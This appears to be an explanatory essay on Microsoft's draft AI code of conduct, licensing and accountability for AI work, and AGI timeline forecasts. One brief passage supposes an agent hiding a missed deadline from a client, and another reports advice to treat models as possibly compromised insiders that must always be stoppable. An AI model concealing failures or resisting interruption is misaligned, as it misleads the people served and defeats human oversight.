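Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it. The model must also accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and stay within the scope people have authorised.

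Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not trained its current models on the code. The company opened the code to public comment for six weeks and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code therefore shows what Microsoft thinks professional conduct requires, but it is not yet evidence that a model can behave that way.

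Microsoft's central rule resembles one that professionals already follow. A lawyer, for example, must give up a case rather than help a client commit fraud. But the rule works only if the model reports the failure. Suppose an agent has to file a tax return by midnight and the manager who must approve it is asleep. Under the rule, the agent should miss the deadline rather than file without approval. If it reports this clearly, the firm can pay a small penalty and apologise, but an agent that hid the problem could leave the client thinking the return was filed.

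The draft puts Microsoft's code first, then the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model), and then the user's instructions. This is an important difference from professional ethics, under which a lawyer's duty to the client outranks the law firm's commercial interests. If a bank deployed a financial adviser built on a Microsoft model, the bank would be the operator and the customer would be the user. If the bank told the model to recommend the bank's own funds, the model would be right to obey unless the code or the law forbade it, but a professional adviser who must act in the customer's interest could not follow that instruction.

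Microsoft also rejects legal personhood for AI, according to The Indian Express's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. This is consistent with treating the model as a tool, but it means Microsoft can't later claim the model is responsible for the work, and either the company or its customer has to be responsible instead.

In October, Nadella advised customers to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and to ensure that an authorised person could always stop it in the middle of a task, The Next Web reported. Companies already know how to do much of this. They require one employee to approve a payment that another has prepared, and they limit which files each person can open. But while the threat of prison may deter an employee from stealing, a model has no career or savings to lose, so punishing it achieves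 nothing. Controls on a model therefore have to prevent or catch its mistakes.

### Will licensing rules keep people in the job?

One view is that licensed professionals will still be needed however capable AI becomes. Clients can't judge professional work for themselves, so the law gives them someone who has a reason to be careful and a duty to pay for mistakes. An AI model has neither, and making it more capable wouldn't change that. On this view, even an AI system that never made an error would need a lawyer to sign its briefs, just as a company with an excellent finance department still needs an auditor.

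Even if someone must answer for the work, it need not be a human professional, because a company can answer too. A company has more money than most solo practitioners, and people already trust companies rather than individual experts for the safety of medicines and lifts. A human signature can also become a formality. If a doctor has 20 seconds to approve each prescription renewal the AI proposes, the patient gets little protection, and the doctor takes the blame for a decision that the AI effectively made.

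Accountability also protects fewer jobs than it seems to. A rule that a lawyer must sign each contract doesn't limit how many contracts one lawyer may sign in a day. The time needed to check them does limit the number, but a firm can check less, as the software company that He and colleagues studied did. A profession could therefore lose most of its members even if its work still required a licence.

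The opposing view is that licensing rules will give way once AI is cheaper and demonstrably safer. There is a precedent in Texas, where a federal judge ruled in January 1999 that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people prepare wills and contracts, amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the legislature exempted software that clearly stated it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court cancelled the ban on the program. Utah has now made a similar exception for prescriptions without changing the statute. In Congress, a bill introduced in January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration approved it.

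This view depends heavily on the word "demonstrably". Texas changed its law without proof that the program was as good as a lawyer, so low prices and public demand may matter more than safety data. But professions lobby to keep their exclusive rights, and Illinois moved towards stricter rules in the same year that England's regulator authorised Garfield.Law. A few well-publicised deaths after automated renewals could stop the change in medicine for years, even if doctors would have made more mistakes.

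Routine work with a clear record of results is the most likely to stop requiring a human signature first. A prescription renewal, for example, is easy to repeat, a doctor can correct many mistakes at the next appointment, and a state can count hospital admissions afterwards. Court advocacy is much less likely to change soon, because judges control who appears before them and more than 2,000 cases of invented or misused legal authorities have given them reasons to insist on a lawyer they can punish. Project managers and marketing staff do not need a licence, so an employer who trusts the system can hand over their work immediately.

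## Forecasts of when it will arrive

Forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to the end of the century, but forecasters are often predicting different things. The dates alone would therefore be of little help to an employer deciding whether to train new project managers or wait for AI.

### The forecasts side by side

It is too early to judge Suleyman's forecast about professional tasks, because the period he gave runs from February to August 2027. Dario Amodei has been bolder and believes AI will beat people "in almost everything" by 2027 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). In September 2026, he urged AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), which suggests that he still expects fast progress.

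Sam Altman has been vaguer. In a September 2025 interview, he said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, no model could do things that people cannot. He could also imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future", a smaller share than Suleyman's "most" and with no date. Altman has since dismissed AGI as a poorly defined term but, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

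Shane Legg thought in September 2026 that it was premature to say anyone had achieved AGI. He stood by his estimate of a 50% chance that "minimal AGI", with the mental abilities of a typical person, would arrive by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In November he provisionally put the chance that it would arrive before 2028 at 65%, Digg reported.

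In December 2025, Demis Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and later that year he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Progress with agents explains part of the change, and Hassabis has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. His standard for AGI is still high. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes his "Einstein test", in which a system that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to work out general relativity.

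Gary Marcus shares Hassabis's definition of AGI but expects it to arrive later. In June, Marcus wrote in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) that AGI would not arrive this decade and that AI was not even close. He agreed with Hassabis's view from January, when Hassabis still put AGI five to ten years away and counted physical skill as a requirement. Hassabis has since moved to an earlier date, but Marcus was still unimpressed when GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

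Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows AI closely, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough for most such work but is easily confused and poor at acting on its own initiative. He allows for later dates because written notes may never make up for a lack of continual learning, or a shortage of computing power around 2028 may slow progress.

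AI researchers as a group expect a longer wait. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 of them in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines will be able to take over every occupation by 2098.

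| Forecaster | What will arrive | When | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | AI that automates most professional tasks done at a computer | February to August 2027 | February 2026 |
| Amodei | AI better than people at almost everything | By 2027 | 2025 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Second half of 2026 |
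| Altman | AI that does things people cannot | By 2030 | September 2025 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% chance by 2034 | 2026 |
| Marcus | The full range of human abilities | Not this decade | June 2026 |
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% chance by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI researchers | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 | December 2024 |

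These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they define AGI differently. A machine that could invent a theory of physics could very probably prepare a company's accounts, so if Hassabis is right, professional-grade AGI should also arrive by about 2029. But even if Suleyman's system arrives on time, Marcus could still be right that no machine will match Einstein this decade. Alexander's definition is the closest to Suleyman's, but it is stricter because it covers whole jobs.

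### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had already found a gap like the 56-year difference between the researchers' two answers, but of 69 years. Its combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same chance by 2116 that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

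The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that were better and cheaper at every task should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but AI Impacts asked what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. A more likely explanation is that people think of small pieces of work, such as translating a page, when asked about "every task", but picture a surgeon or a judge when asked about "every occupation".

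The form of the question could also affect the answer. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half estimated the chance after 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is not a date on which researchers agreed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range rather than a single date. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

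All these dates are for something much harder than professional-grade AGI. They are also old, since even the researchers in the latest survey answered before the agents of 2025 and 2026 existed. Only about 10% of those invited to that survey replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

A smaller survey by Cybernews in October 2026 produced much earlier dates. It asked 103 AI researchers about systems that equal a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought such systems already existed, another 24% expected them within two years and 19% within three to five. Yet 52% thought that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the researchers must therefore believe both that AGI requires a breakthrough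 and that it already exists or will within five years. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has already happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed a forecast from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower, but expected 23% of the panel to disagree, would have answered 23%. The institute corrected the report after readers complained, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

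### Panels, markets and the delay before use

A panel such as LEAP has an advantage over an occasional survey because it questions the same kinds of people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among its members. Anyone who relies on the panel assumes that expertise in AI or economics makes people good at forecasting. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the experts expected in 2025 that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%.

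On prediction platforms, people give probabilities and earn points or money if they are right. This works best when a question has a clear answer and the reward comes soon. A question about AGI in the 2030s meets neither condition, unlike a question about a benchmark score next December. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the central estimates for AGI in early 2026 were in the 2030s, both from prediction markets and from models based on growth in computing power.

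Even an accurate date for the technology wouldn't show when it will change employment. Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster.

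Economists make a similar distinction. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study in which 69 economists put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%. In that scenario, AI would complete years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. The economists expected that this would lower the share of American adults working or looking for work from about 62% to 59%, which would be a large drop for so short a period but far from the end of office work.

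Economists at the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, worked out the consequences of faster automation in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the most extreme of the paper's three scenarios, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economy then grows 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If Suleyman meant that companies would hand over most professional tasks to AI by August 2027, he was predicting a more extreme change about three years sooner. His forecast is much more believable if he meant only that AI would be able to do those tasks.

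### Extending the trends

Forecasters can also extend the trend in past results. METR's time horizons are popular for this because they put old and new models on one scale. In February 2026 the best model had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and that spring the best 80% horizon was about four hours. This table shows estimates of when AI could complete a month-long software task, which takes a person about 167 working hours. The last row gives a 99% horizon, estimated with Toby Ord's formula.

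| Required chance of success | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 80% | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 99% | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

Raising the required reliability from 50% to 99% delays the date by two years at the faster pace and by more than three at the slower one. The 99% row is only an illustration, since Ord's formula doesn't fit the data exactly. The whole table depends on two assumptions: that the trend continues and that progress on tidy software tasks is a good guide to progress on other work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* warned in May 2025 that METR's study was not evidence of AGI within five years. Progress has since sped up, but the warning against treating a software trend as a trend for all jobs is still sound.

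*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), by a team at MIT, extends a trend that is closer to Suleyman's goal. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's answers to over 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

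That would meet a generous reading of professional-grade AGI. But the standard is "minimally sufficient" quality, which may be lower than a regular professional's, and the tasks leave out meetings and long projects. Mertens and colleagues also found that AI improves gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If they are right, professional-grade AGI may have no single arrival date. AI would do a little more of accountants' work each year, and people would disagree about when it had reached "most" of it.

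### AI that speeds up AI research

A simple extrapolation could predict too late a date if AI helps to build better AI. Some forecasters therefore model how much AI speeds up research, and how much that speedup improves the next model. Their main assumption is that more research effort can make up for limited computing power and slow experiments. Alexander calls this one of the largest gaps in his own forecast, because the process could stall for lack of computing power or become extremely fast.

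Researchers are divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at the leading AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely progress was to speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, gave 8%.

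METR's study of Anthropic provides the best evidence so far that a speed-up has begun. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this with Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

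Making six years of progress in two would require three times the old rate, the top of METR's range of plausible values. An outcome that superforecasters thought very unlikely is therefore no longer far-fetched, at least at one company. But METR's estimate could be too high. Its index concentrates on work that is easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison, Infobae reported.

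Several forecasters brought their dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, now thinks an "intelligence explosion" will happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. Todd's calculation depends on the last tasks being about as easy to automate as the first, which the bottleneck models give good reason to doubt.

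#### What this means for work that is hard to check

The finding is much less informative about law or project management. METR itself describes the effect on broader and less well-specified tasks as more uncertain, according to the German translation of its text in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

Suppose an AI accountant is four years away at the old rate of progress, and still needs to improve both at calculations that a computer can check and at judging what a client needs. If both skills improve twice as fast, it will take two years. If only the calculations improve faster, it will still take four, because the system is no use without the judgement.

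Faster research could also improve judgement somewhat by producing better ways to grade work that has no answer key, and METR's staff found that models had become noticeably better at designing tests within a year. But training a model in legal judgement also takes experienced lawyers' time, and AI doesn't give them more of it. Nobody has published a measurement of whether judgement is also improving twice as fast, so anyone who halves the time left until professional-grade AGI because of METR's finding is assuming that it is.

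### How well have forecasters done?

AI progress over the past 18 months was faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

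| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
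| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He attributes some of his errors to failing to think in ratios. On a steady trend, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% should next reach 8%, not 6%.

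These results are a good reason to distrust very late dates from the same forecasters, but they are weak evidence that professional-grade AGI will arrive soon. Most of the measures are benchmark scores or revenue, and none is a count of jobs. An AI company can earn more by selling to lawyers without its product replacing any of them. The measures also aren't independent, because better models raise all of them at once. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

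Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking. An earlier Open Philanthropy study of forecasts on the platform Metaculus also found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks.

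Predictions about work have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and four had failed. The failures included Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Anthropic reported reaching that level in its own code in September 2026, so Amodei may have been early about his own company, but this is little evidence about other companies. The website grades the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and five are too few for a firm conclusion.

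Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. Applying this rule to Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months gives a range from February 2027 to August 2030. That range is probably too early for full professional projects, because Todd based his rule mainly on leaders' predictions about benchmarks and revenue, which have been more accurate than their predictions about work.

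Most forecasters should probably give wider ranges. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini points out in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that the ranges for one question were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right. People who expected rapid progress and people who doubted it were both overconfident.

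### Who gains from an early or late date?

Suleyman, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all lead businesses that sell AI. Predicting an early date can attract investors and persuade customers to buy so they don't fall behind, while missing that date has few consequences. Elon Musk, whose company also develops AI, had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said that AGI could arrive that year, Angelo reported.

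In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American workers in general how much of their own jobs AI could do by 2030. More than half of the staff said 80% or more, but only 5% of the workers did. The staff may be influenced by their shares in the company and by colleagues who believe in its product. But they also use models that the public hasn't seen, and much of their work is programming, where AI is strongest, so both groups could be right about their own jobs.

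Company leaders' commercial motives are a reason to examine the evidence they choose to publish, but they don't make the leaders' forecasts wrong. Todd's results suggest that ignoring those forecasts would have been a mistake. METR's study came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic decided which parts to remove. KSL reported that METR takes no payment from AI companies but relies on them for access and free use of their models. Critics told Mother Jones that this dependence weakens METR as a check on Anthropic. However, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, so the finding was not purely advertising.

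Critics have incentives too. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic and a newsletter whose readers expect scepticism, which makes it harder for him to change his mind. According to Todd, Marcus called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy", though it correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics. People who warn of disaster attract donations and readers by giving early dates. Academics have less to gain from their forecasts, but they usually lack access to the newest models, which may be one reason they expect slower progress.

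A forecaster can make these motives matter less by stating beforehand what would change the forecast. In April 2026 a researcher wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that good evidence of a much larger speed-up than he expected would substantially shorten his timelines. Suleyman has set no such test, so in August 2027 he could point to the many short documents that AI writes well and a critic to the projects it fails to finish, without either having to admit a mistake.
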